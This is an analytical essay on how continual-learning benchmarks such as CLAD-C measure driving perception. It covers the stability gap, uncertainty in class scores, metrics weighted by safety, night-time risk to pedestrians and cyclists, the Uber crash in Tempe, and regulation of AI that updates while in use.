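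The final and average scores can rank methods differently in real experiments too. In *ContinualDrive*, the planner whose score fell to 0.318 without replay had trained only small added layers. Retraining all its weights gave a higher final score of 0.538. But averaged over the tests after each of the seven groups of scenes, full retraining scored lower (0.673) than the added layers (0.726), though the statistical evidence for this reversal was borderline. The version with added layers had scored well until it trained on the last group of scenes. When that group came fourth, the score recovered after the next update, so the final score depended heavily on the order of the groups. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the final, average and worst scores together.

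### What happens between the tests

CLAD-C tests the model at the end of each period, about 115 to 675 batches after the previous test. By then the model has had the whole period to adapt to the current conditions, so a model that fails badly at nightfall but recovers before the test gets the same score as one that never failed.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars showed that such failures are common. They tested networks after every update instead of once per task. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply and then partly or fully recovered. They called this drop the stability gap and found it in methods based on replay, distillation and penalties on changing the weights.

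Their explanation for replay is that the network already classifies the stored samples well at the moment of the switch, so those samples produce almost no correction. If the network gives a stored daytime cyclist a probability of 99%, the correction to the cyclist score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. For a new night-time cyclist with a probability of 20%, the correction is 0.8, eighty times as large. At first, the weights therefore change mainly to fit the new samples. The stored samples produce large corrections only once the network misclassifies them, and the network then relearns them. A penalty on changed weights has the same weakness, because it is zero until the weights have changed.

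To measure the gap, De Lange and colleagues record the lowest accuracy the network reaches on each earlier task after learning it, then average these minimums. The result depends on how often they test. A network learning handwritten digits with replay recovered almost all of its lost accuracy within a hundred updates, so its average minimum was 73.0% when they tested after every update, 77.4% after every ten, and 91.3% after every hundred.

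The gap was also large in online learning. On the digits, forgetting measured at the ends of tasks was about 5 points, but accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy at the end was 41.8%, although accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to zero at least once.

These two tests add new classes with each task, which CLAD-C does not do. In a third test, which is closer to a change of light, De Lange and colleagues kept all ten digits and rotated the images further with each task. When they increased the rotation per task from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the average minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Larger changes in appearance deepened the temporary drop much more than they lowered the standard score.

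None of this shows how deep the gap is on CLAD-C, where all six classes keep coming back and the networks start pretrained. But the most abrupt changes in the stream, between motorway and city, happen within the periods, so tests at the end of each period can easily miss their effects.

### Newer work on the stability gap

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began. They conclude that better replay alone cannot remove this drop, called the stability gap, and that the path the weights take during training also matters. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites another result in which the gap appeared even when all tasks came from the same distribution.

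In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) try to change that path by temporarily amplifying the network's internal signals when its predictions become uncertain, which speeds up learning. This reduced the stability gap on several image datasets but did not remove it. They consider the gap especially harmful in online learning, because people may be using the model while it is still training.

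*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the weights can move from their values at the end of the previous task. The pull back towards those values strengthens when the weights go beyond a set distance and weakens when they return. In a stream of 100 tasks with two classes each, a pretrained network with small trainable additions ended with 0.7% accuracy under a standard optimizer, 73.1% with STABLE and 79.9% with joint training. This fits the idea that instability just after a task switch also causes much of the lasting forgetting. Using the method on CLAD-C would take some adaptation, because it requires markers for the end of each task, which that stream lacks.

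The gap also appears outside image recognition. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained four algorithms on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each new task was the same problem with its measurements scrambled differently. All four algorithms got much worse at earlier tasks after at least one switch, although they could keep training on every earlier task.

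### Kinds of error

Mean class accuracy depends on how many answers in each class are correct, not on what the wrong answers were. A model that mistakes 300 cyclists for pedestrians loses as much accuracy as one that mistakes them for trucks. The score doesn't show whether a car would treat the two mistakes alike, which depends on how dangerous each one is.

False alarms about rare classes also lower the score very little. Suppose a model recognises all 174 test tricycles but also labels 1% of the cars as tricycles. That is 248 cars, so only 41% of the objects it calls tricycles are tricycles. Yet car accuracy falls by only one point and mean class accuracy by 0.17 points. This matters for methods that raise the scores of rare classes to compensate for their rarity. If such a method recognised two more tricycles but made these 248 errors, its mean class accuracy would still rise slightly.

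### How much of a score is chance

The test images are a sample of what a car might meet, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a class has n independent test objects and the model recognises a share A of them, the standard error of A is √(A(1 − A)/n). About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

For 174 tricycles and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the range is 7.3 points either way. Tricycles make up a sixth of the mean, so they alone add an uncertainty of about 1.2 points either way. If the other five classes are at 80%, the whole mean is uncertain by about 1.3 points. Tricycles account for almost 90% of that mean's variance, although they are less than 0.4% of the test objects. Plain accuracy at 80% would be uncertain by only 0.4 points.

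Because the classes have equal weights, one tricycle counts for as much as 143 cars, so a few tricycles classified correctly or incorrectly by chance can change the result. Second and third place in the 2021 challenge were 1.0 point apart, equivalent to about ten tricycles at every test. The winner's lead of 3.1 points is harder to attribute to such chance. The test set would need about 1,000 tricycles to reduce their contribution to this chance variation to half a point.

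Averaging over six tests does not help much, because every test uses the same tricycles. A tricycle that is hard to recognise because it is half in shadow will probably be hard to recognise in all six.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than their separate scores suggest, because both are tested on the same images and only the objects on which they disagree affect the difference. If two models disagreed on 40 of the 174 tricycles, the uncertainty in the difference between their means from tricycles alone would still be about 1.2 points, or about 0.8 if they disagreed on 20. Calculating this uncertainty requires each model's prediction for each image, but the CLAD paper gives only one AMCA per entry.

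All these figures depend on the test objects being independent, but neighbouring frames often show the same object. Suppose each tricycle appears in three pictures on average, and the results for pictures of the same tricycle have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula used earlier for trucks, the 174 pictures then count as about 67 independent ones, and their contribution to the uncertainty grows from 1.2 to 2.0 points.

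Resampling can account for repeated views of the same object. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws objects at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates the score. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the range. If the researcher draws whole recordings instead of single objects, all views of the same tricycle stay together. Li and colleagues resampled whole driving logs in *ContinualDrive* to check their main results.

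Even a careful bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. It leaves out the variation between training runs, which was about three points of AMCA in experiments by Sójka and colleagues.

### Scores that would show more

Several other scores could expose failures that the mean conceals. In the table below, an imaginary model recognises 90% of everything except where stated.

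| Failure | Plain accuracy | Mean class accuracy | Worst class | Worst class in one kind of light | Lowest class accuracy at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists at 45% at night | 88.8% | 86.9% | 71.6% | 45.0% | 71.6% |
| Tricycles at 60% | 89.9% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Cyclists at 45% for fifty batches after a switch, then back to 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.0% |

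Worst-class accuracy is the simplest of these measures, and it exposes a class with zero accuracy that a good average can hide. But on CLAD-C the worst class will often be tricycles, and then the score has the full uncertainty of the tricycle accuracy, 7 points either way, while mean class accuracy takes on only a sixth of it. Worst-class accuracy also ignores every other class, so if tricycles stay at 60%, cyclists can fall from 90% to 61% without changing the score.

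A table of accuracy by class and light would show the failure on night-time cyclists directly. Verwimp and colleagues plot their baselines' accuracy by class and, separately, by day and night, so their charts don't show which class fails at night. The twelve combinations of class and light have to be reported separately. An equally weighted average of the twelve would help little, because the cyclist failure would lower it by 3.75 points instead of 3.1.

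Some night-time class scores would be rough. The test set has 69 night-time tricycles, so a result of 60% would have an uncertainty of nearly 12 points either way. These tricycles are probably all from Guangzhou, which also has 69 in the test set, while the other two cities together have 105, the same as the daytime total. A low night-time score could therefore reflect unfamiliar vehicles as well as darkness.

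The lowest accuracy over time is the only score in the table that reveals the temporary failure, and only if the tests are frequent enough. More frequent testing need not take more computation. CLAD-C has about 2,225 batches, so testing after every ten would mean 222 tests. With 174 objects from each class per test, that would take about 232,000 classifications, fewer than the 281,000 that six tests on the full set require now. Choosing the objects by class matters because 1,000 objects chosen at random would include only about four tricycles.

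Small test samples make the minimum accuracy look worse than it is, because the lowest of many noisy results is partly bad luck. On the handwritten digits, De Lange and colleagues found an average minimum accuracy of 72.3% with the full test set and 69.4% with samples of 100 images. They also propose measuring the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests. This measure needs no task boundaries, so it would suit a stream like CLAD-C.

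Reporting each class's recall with a confidence interval would show how uncertain it is. Standard interval formulas apply to simple proportions, so *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* uses them only for plain accuracy and uses the bootstrap for other scores. The recall of a single class is also a simple proportion, so the formulas work there if the pictures are independent. The choice of formula matters for small classes. If a model recognised all 13 daytime pedestrians in the validation set, the textbook formula above would give 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, would run from 77% to 100%. The model could therefore still miss more than one in five daytime pedestrians outside the validation set.

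None of these scores measures false alarms or shows which classes the model confuses. Researchers can show both by publishing the full table of true classes against predicted ones, which has 36 entries for six classes. Readers can then find what share of the objects the model labelled "tricycle" are tricycles, or how many cyclists it misclassified as trucks.

Averages can also stay flat while a model gains some abilities and loses others. Li and colleagues counted the individual driving scenes that a planner passed or failed. Across twelve runs with one planner, scenes from groups it had already learned went from pass to fail 116 times by the end of training and from fail to pass 117 times. The totals hardly changed, although the planner now failed in scenes it had handled safely before. The same analysis of CLAD-C would count every cyclist that the model recognised before an update and missed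 afterwards. Two training runs of the same method also disagree on individual cases, so some of these changes would be noise, and the count should be compared with the differences between repeated runs.

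## Which classes and which errors matter for safety

Mean class accuracy gives every class the same weight, so trams count as much as pedestrians. This corrects for rarity but ignores who is likely to be hurt. A class is safety-relevant if its members are likely to be badly hurt when the vehicle fails to recognise them. In CLAD-C these are pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles, whose riders usually have little protection in a collision. Trams and buses are rarer in the training stream than pedestrians or cyclists, but their heavy steel bodies give passengers more protection. If an update raises accuracy on trams by ten points and lowers it on pedestrians by ten, mean class accuracy stays the same even though the model has become more dangerous.

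American crash records give a rough measure of how vulnerable each group is in a crash. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024 and about 71,600 were injured, or ten injuries for each death. Among all road users the ratio was 62 to one. For cyclists, NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 deaths and about 52,900 injuries, or 48 to one. By this measure, pedestrians differ from road users as a whole much more than cyclists do, though the ratio also depends on how many minor injuries are recorded. The agency counts pedal tricycles as cycles, so it has no separate figure for their riders.

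### Deaths after dark

Most of these deaths happen in the conditions for which CLAD-C has the fewest training examples.

| Class | US deaths in 2024 that occurred in the dark | CLAD-C training objects at night | CLAD-C test objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 76% | 19% | 62% |
| Cyclists | 52% | 16% | 41% |

The comparison is loose because it sets American deaths against Chinese footage. Darkness is also not the only cause, since NHTSA reports that the driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking in 43% of fatal pedestrian crashes. Still, the figures suggest that accuracy at night deserves more weight than the test set gives it. The imaginary model that recognised 90% of every class by day and 60% at night scored 71.5% on pedestrians in the CLAD-C test set. It would score 66% if day and night were weighted by their shares of American pedestrian deaths, leaving out dawn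 and dusk.

GHSA (2026), the association of US state road safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, which would be the third yearly decline in a row. It puts the drop at 7%, but the projection is only 5% below the federal count for 2024.

### Automatic braking at night

Many new cars brake automatically when they detect a pedestrian ahead, but tests show that this is much harder at night. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. In a similar test in 2019, no car avoided the dummy at night. In the 2025 test, recent versions of the same models avoided it 60% of the time, though results varied by model.

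After dark, some cars avoided the dummy more often when it wore the reflective clothing that road workers use, but others failed to detect it at all. By day, the cars avoided the dummy in this clothing 95% of the time, according to AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*. A collision in a braking test doesn't prove that perception failed, because the test covers everything from the sensors to the brakes, but a car that stops detecting a person because of a change of clothes clearly has a perception problem.

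Crash records show a similar gap between day and night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has found that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). In 2022, however, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reported that at night, on roads without streetlights, crash risk was no different for vehicles with pedestrian braking. IIHS was then developing a night test, and its current pedestrian rating covers day and night (*Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*). Its top award now requires a good result in this rating, and 45 vehicles had earned the award by March 2026 (IIHS, 2026).

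Cyclists get less attention in US crash prevention testing. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, tested two systems that respond to cyclists and noted that nobody in the United States evaluated or required this feature. The IIHS award criteria for 2026 include crash prevention tests with a pedestrian, a car, a motorcycle and a lorry trailer, but not a bicycle.

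### What continual learning studies report for each class

Verwimp and colleagues plot each class's accuracy over time, but only for their two baselines, and give no table of values. For the three best challenge entries, they report only the average, so readers cannot tell how much of the winner's large lead over fine-tuning came from pedestrians.

The Bologna team's slides give fine-tuning figures for some classes, including the 71% for cyclists and zero for tricycles mentioned earlier. The team's later paper, on its improved method, reports averages over all classes.

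For detection, the CLAD-D winner published a score for each class. All three safety-relevant classes scored lower than cars, with tricycles far behind. Witte and colleagues also give results for each class, including the worst case, a detector that completely stopped detecting riders and bicycles.

Most other studies report only averages. These include Zhuang and colleagues' study of frozen features on CLAD-C, Tian and colleagues' study of a detector that reloads earlier adjustments, and Muralidhara and colleagues' study of separate day and night experts. None of the continual learning results described so far includes a figure for pedestrians or cyclists at night.

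Such figures would take little extra work to publish, because mean class accuracy and mean average precision are both calculated from a score for each class. *DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) edits a detector's training images to show other conditions, such as snow, while keeping the road users in place. It plots results for pedestrians and cars separately under each kind of disturbance, and the results for pedestrians improved under all of them. The detector is trained in the ordinary way rather than continually, so the paper offers evidence about reporting and data but doesn't test forgetting.

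### What each mistake costs

Class accuracy counts all errors equally, but their consequences on the road differ. The severity weights below are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the calculation.

| What the system reports for a cyclist | Likely consequence | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | The car gives way but expects someone slower | 1 |
| Car | The car avoids a collision course but expects the cyclist to keep to a lane, and may pass too close | 5 |
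| Nothing | The car does not react | 50 |

Even the least serious error, such as classifying a cyclist as a pedestrian, can matter. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s covers 10 metres in two seconds, while someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers less than 3. A planner using the walking speed would misplace the cyclist by about 7 metres.

Suppose a detector is penalised 1 point for reporting a cyclist as a pedestrian, 5 for reporting one as a car, and 50 for missing one. Detectors A and B each get 100 out of 1,000 cyclists wrong, so both recognise 90%. A reports 90 as pedestrians and 10 as cars, for a total penalty of 140. B reports 50 as pedestrians and 30 as cars, and misses 20, for a total of 1,200. Detector C reports 150 cyclists as pedestrians and makes no other errors. It recognises only 85%, but its total penalty is 150, far below B's.

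CLAD-C cannot measure missed objects, the most harmful error in the table, because its classifier only labels objects that someone has already cut out of the image. A detector can miss objects, but mean average precision may still rank its errors in the wrong order of harm. In Acharya and Kanan's analysis of their CLAD-D detector, wrong labels lowered mean average precision far more than missed objects did. But hundreds of those wrong labels were cyclists labeled as pedestrians or the reverse, which do little harm under these assumptions, so the missed objects could easily be more dangerous.

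False alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes for nothing can be hit from behind. Suppose the harm of a false alarm is 2, the harm of a miss is 50, and p is the probability that a cyclist is there. Braking is then the better choice whenever 50p is greater than 2(1 − p), which is true for any p above 3.8%. A system that brakes only when p is above 50% in effect treats a false alarm as at least as bad as a miss.

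### The Tempe crash and unstable labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how the system's classification of her changed.

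| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
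| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. Each time the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the woman as something that had just appeared, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new prediction, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

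The speeds and distances in the report imply that the car was about 50 metres away when the first "bicycle" label appeared. Steady braking at about 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time, within the system's limit of 7 m/s². When the system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had just over 20 metres left and would have needed to brake at more than 8 m/s². The system then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

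Unstable labels were only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The system's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although 73% of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred away from intersections. A steady "bicycle" label might therefore not have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber later changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.

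The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking active and with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked on a dark road.

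Accuracy on separate pictures does not reveal this instability. Suppose a classifier labels a cyclist ten times a second and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of making no errors in a given second. Real errors tend to cluster, so more seconds would be free of errors, but the class accuracy would still be 90%. CLAD-C cannot measure how steady a label is, because its frames are ten seconds apart. A test of a continual learner would need video that follows each road user from frame to frame. It would also need to check whether updating the model changes a label while the car is approaching someone.

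### People too far away to be in the test

Verwimp and colleagues removed objects smaller than 1,024 pixels from CLAD-C, and this cut removes people at much shorter distances than vehicles. In a simple camera model, an object of height h and width w at distance d measures fh/d by fw/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. Its box therefore reaches the limit of 1,024 pixels at

d = f × √(h × w) / 32.

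The drivers used various phones and dashboard recorders, so no single focal length applies. The table assumes 1,500 pixels and typical sizes.

| Object | Height and width | Drops out beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.7 m × 0.5 m | 43 m |
| Cyclist from behind | 1.7 m × 0.6 m | 47 m |
| Car from behind | 1.5 m × 1.8 m | 77 m |
| Cyclist from the side | 1.7 m × 1.8 m | 82 m |
| Truck from behind | 3.5 m × 2.5 m | 139 m |

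A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 63 metres to stop, covering 22 metres during a one-second reaction time and 41 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If it first recognised a stationary cyclist at 47 metres, it would hit them at about 50 km/h. To stop within 47 metres, it could be travelling at most about 67 km/h. CLAD-C therefore does not test recognition at the distance where a car on a fast road would have to start reacting.

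The gap is less serious in some situations. At 50 km/h the car needs only 30 metres to stop. If the cyclist is riding ahead at 15 km/h, a car at 80 km/h only has to slow to that speed, which requires an initial distance of about 45 metres between them. The distance at which the cyclist drops out also scales with the focal length. For a cyclist seen from behind, it would be 32 metres at 1,000 pixels and 63 metres at 2,000.

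Removing occluded objects creates another gap, because a person stepping out between parked cars is partly hidden at first, and the car may have very little time to react. Verwimp and colleagues do not report how many objects of each class the two filters removed, so the effect on pedestrians and cyclists is unknown.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

A detection score can weight each object so that missing a person in danger lowers the score more than missing a person who is not. The simplest weight depends on distance. A better one depends on the time before the car reaches the person, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A third approach runs the planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the planned path differs.

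The three can give different results. Suppose a detector in a car travelling at 50 km/h misses four people, including two cyclists riding at 18 km/h.

| Missed person | Distance | Time until the car reaches them | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing on the pavement | 15 m | 1.1 s | None |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 35 m | 2.5 s | Brake |
| Cyclist ahead in the same lane | 40 m | 4.5 s | Slow down or move over |
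| Oncoming cyclist in the other lane | 60 m | 3.2 s | None |

Weights based on distance or time rank the pedestrian on the pavement above the one crossing the road, even though the car doesn't need to respond to the one on the pavement. Only weights based on the effect on the car's path rank the crossing pedestrian first, but they ignore the person on the pavement, who might step into the road a moment later.

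None of the CLAD results described so far uses weights of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who measured how often planned paths led to a collision. A collision rate shows whether better perception makes the path safer, but not which class or error is responsible.

The main objection to all these scores is that someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which detector scores better. Suppose one detector misses one cyclist at 20 metres and another misses three at 80 metres. If each miss is weighted by 1 divided by the distance, the first detector gets the larger penalty, 0.050 against 0.038. If the weight is 1 divided by the square root of the distance, the second does, 0.34 against 0.22. Both rules give more weight to people who are nearer, and neither is obviously wrong.

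An error's effect on the path depends on the planner, so measuring that effect may not avoid this choice. The system in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If its planner would have chosen much the same path with the correct label, a score based on that planner would have rated the wrong label as nearly harmless.

Unweighted scores also involve a judgement, because they count a missed tram and a missed pedestrian as equally bad. Researchers can limit the problem by publishing the errors themselves and checking whether a ranking stays the same under different weights. In the earlier example, detector A beats detector B whenever missing a cyclist or reporting one as a car is worse than reporting one as a pedestrian, so people can prefer A without agreeing on exact weights. Detector C's lead over B is less secure, because it disappears if all errors are equally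 bad.

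## From a benchmark score to a claim about reliability

A carmaker might argue that a perception model with a higher average mean class accuracy (AMCA) makes a more reliable vehicle. The argument depends on five premises:

- The test resembles the road.
- The average reflects how well the model recognises each safety-relevant class in each kind of light.
- A model that is better at naming cut-out objects is also better at finding them in a whole scene.
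- Performance holds between tests and after later updates.
- Fewer perception errors mean less harm.

### Does the test resemble the road?

CLAD-C's images come from real drives, with uneven classes and natural changes of light, so the benchmark resembles driving far more than shuffled photographs of animals do. Comparing two models is also easier than predicting how well either will do on the road. If night-time objects are harder to recognise both in the test and on the road, the model that scores higher in the test may well do better on the road too, even if neither model's accuracy there matches its test score.

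But CLAD-C lacks information about what the road users were doing. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether driving data covers the dangerous situations. It starts from 95 kinds of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, identified in a large American study of ordinary drivers. Scenes of about ten seconds are selected using sensor data, such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, and people label the conflicts in some of them. A large model that can read images learns from these labels and labels more scenes. A small model then learns to predict the labels from features the car has already computed. This takes much less computation, but the small model also learns the large model's mistakes.

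CLAD-C has labels for the city, weather, road type and time of day, but not for whether a cyclist was crossing in front of the car or riding in the next lane. The European rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, list six situations with cyclists that manufacturers can use to derive tests. A model might recognise nearly all cyclists riding ahead and few of those crossing, and its CLAD-C accuracy for cyclists would not show the difference.

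A benchmark of this size also cannot measure harm directly. The CLAD-C training stream covers less than eleven hours. The European rules give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, and a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit.

### A better average and the classes behind it

Gains in AMCA have sometimes come mainly from rare classes, as they seem to have done when Graffieti and colleagues balanced their replay memory. A higher AMCA is therefore some evidence of better results on cyclists, but only weak evidence, because gains on other classes can hide a loss on cyclists, especially one that occurs only at night.

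Under the European rules, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take road users' vulnerability into account, but it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The manufacturer also sets the conditions in which the car may drive itself, including the time of day and the intensity of light, and the car must recognise when it is outside them. A model that does badly at night could therefore be acceptable in a car that drives itself only by day, and daytime results hardly matter for a night-time taxi, but AMCA combines daytime and night-time results.

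### From naming objects to finding them

Classifiers and detectors often use the same kind of backbone, so training that improves the features for one may help the other. Acharya and Kanan's error analysis showed that detectors are weak at naming objects.

A detector has to both locate and classify objects, however, and an update can improve one while damaging the other. Suppose a detector proposes a suitable box for 95% of the cyclists at night and labels 80% of those correctly, so it finds 76% of the cyclists. If an update raises the share labelled correctly to 85% but lowers the share with a suitable box to 85%, the detector finds only 72%. A classification test would show a gain of five points, because the test data include every box. Those boxes are also more accurate than a detector's, which may cut off a wheel or include half a parked car.

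Researchers could test this premise directly by training the same ten continual learning methods as classifiers and as detectors on one stream, ranking each set by the share of night-time cyclists recognised, and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings largely agreed, researchers could reasonably choose between methods using the classification test, which needs fewer resources.

### A model that changes after its test

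A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. The case for trusting it is strongest when engineers freeze the model afterwards, because the result then stays valid for as long as the roads stay similar. If the model keeps learning, the next batch changes its weights, so its last CLAD-C result describes an earlier version of the model.

Verwimp and colleagues describe the best continual learning method as one whose high accuracy can improve with new data "without sudden performance drops". A high AMCA doesn't guarantee this, because tests at the end of each period can miss temporary failures and averaging can hide lasting ones. Each update can still lower accuracy on a class that passed before.

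The risk grows with the number of updates. If each update independently has a 2% chance of seriously damaging recognition of some safety-relevant class, a car updated weekly has a 65% chance of at least one such failure within a year. Small losses can also accumulate. If engineers accept a one-point drop each time because it could be noise, the total loss can reach ten points after ten updates.

### How the rest of the car absorbs errors

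Other things being equal, a car that recognises more people should hit fewer of them, but how many fewer depends on the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a car has to brake for someone in its path once every ten hours, and one failure in ten is fatal. The indicative European limit would then allow one failure in 100,000 such encounters. A camera model that recognises 90% of people in single pictures misses one in ten, so other parts of the car have to compensate for almost all of its errors.

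Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and rough shape of whatever they hit. It works in complete darkness, but rain and fog scatter the pulses, and black clothing can reflect little light. Radar uses radio waves, which also reveal an object's speed and pass through rain and fog more easily. But its picture is coarse, and the strong echo from a parked car can hide a pedestrian beside it. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar.

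A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera misses 5% of cyclists on dry nights and 30% on rainy ones, while lidar misses 2% and 20%. One encounter in ten happens in rain, and within each kind of weather the two sensors fail independently. The table shows how improving the camera model affects the cases where both sensors miss a cyclist.

| Camera model | Missed by camera | Missed by both |
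|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5% | 0.69% |
| Misses on dry nights fall from 5% to 1% | 3.9% | 0.62% |
| Misses on rainy nights fall from 30% to 20% | 6.5% | 0.49% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of the original camera and lidar would give 0.29%, less than half the true rate at which both miss, because both sensors do badly in rain. The improvement on dry nights almost halves the camera's misses but removes only a tenth of those it shares with the lidar. The improvement on rainy nights looks much smaller when the camera is tested alone, but it removes nearly three times as many shared misses.

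Darkness alone should not make both sensors fail. Their errors coincide when darkness is combined with another problem, such as heavy rain, black clothing or a van that hides half of the person. They can also coincide when a single network interprets data from all the sensors and was trained on very few examples of tricycles at night. The Uber vehicle in Tempe had lidar and radar, but its label for the woman kept changing. In a driver-assistance system with only a camera, the driver is the backup, and darkness impairs both the camera and the driver.

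Tracking links detections of the same object from frame to frame, so it can compensate for a brief error. If a detector misses a cyclist in 10% of frames at random, and the tracker needs three detections in five frames, the tracker fails in fewer than 1% of cases. If the detector instead misses the same 10% of cyclists in every frame, tracking does not help.

Cautious planning can make a wrong label less harmful. A car that slows down for any solid object moving towards its path can avoid a tricycle that it has labelled as a truck. Driving more slowly at night also gives the sensors more time. But the car will also brake more for harmless objects, and it still has to detect that something is there.

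A gain in AMCA therefore reduces harm mainly when it removes errors that would get past all these safeguards. CLAD-C cannot be used to identify such errors because it contains only separate pictures from one camera.

### What standards and rules require

Three standards help manufacturers argue that a system is safe enough. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network that fails to recognise a cyclist in glare. It also requires engineers to search for dangerous situations they do not yet know about. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim but does not detail methods such as deep neural networks. None of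 the three sets a minimum accuracy for cyclists, so the manufacturer has to choose a figure and defend it.

The European rules are binding. Before approval, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its safety management and test the vehicle in selected traffic scenarios. The manufacturer must document the data processing if the system uses "continuous learning algorithms". This wording does not rule out learning in the vehicle, but software updates have to follow UN Regulation 156, which governs how manufacturers manage them. The car must record which software version was running during a collision. If a car changed its own weights every few seconds, an ordinary version number would no longer identify the model in use.

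Positions taken in UN discussions have been more restrictive. FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organisations, said that vehicles should not use self-learning functions in operation. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a UN working party held that new versions of AI software need approval before deployment if they affect an approved function. An expert from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, added that developers would have to freeze and test the software first.

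UN guidance from June 2024 is close to that view. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises it as saying that updates from AI functions must not "significantly modify" certified functions without new certification, and that manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. An update that changes every weight slightly may do no harm, while a small change to the final layer could make the model miss cyclists. A sensible test of significance would therefore be based on the model's errors rather than on how far its weights have moved. An earlier session report on GlobalAutoRegs lists continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to whole fleets, as an issue regulators still had to address.

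Since 2022, the EU had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. New tests require the car to stop for the "smallest relevant object" behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The approval authority sets the pass marks and may add conditions, so it could require the same tests in poor light.

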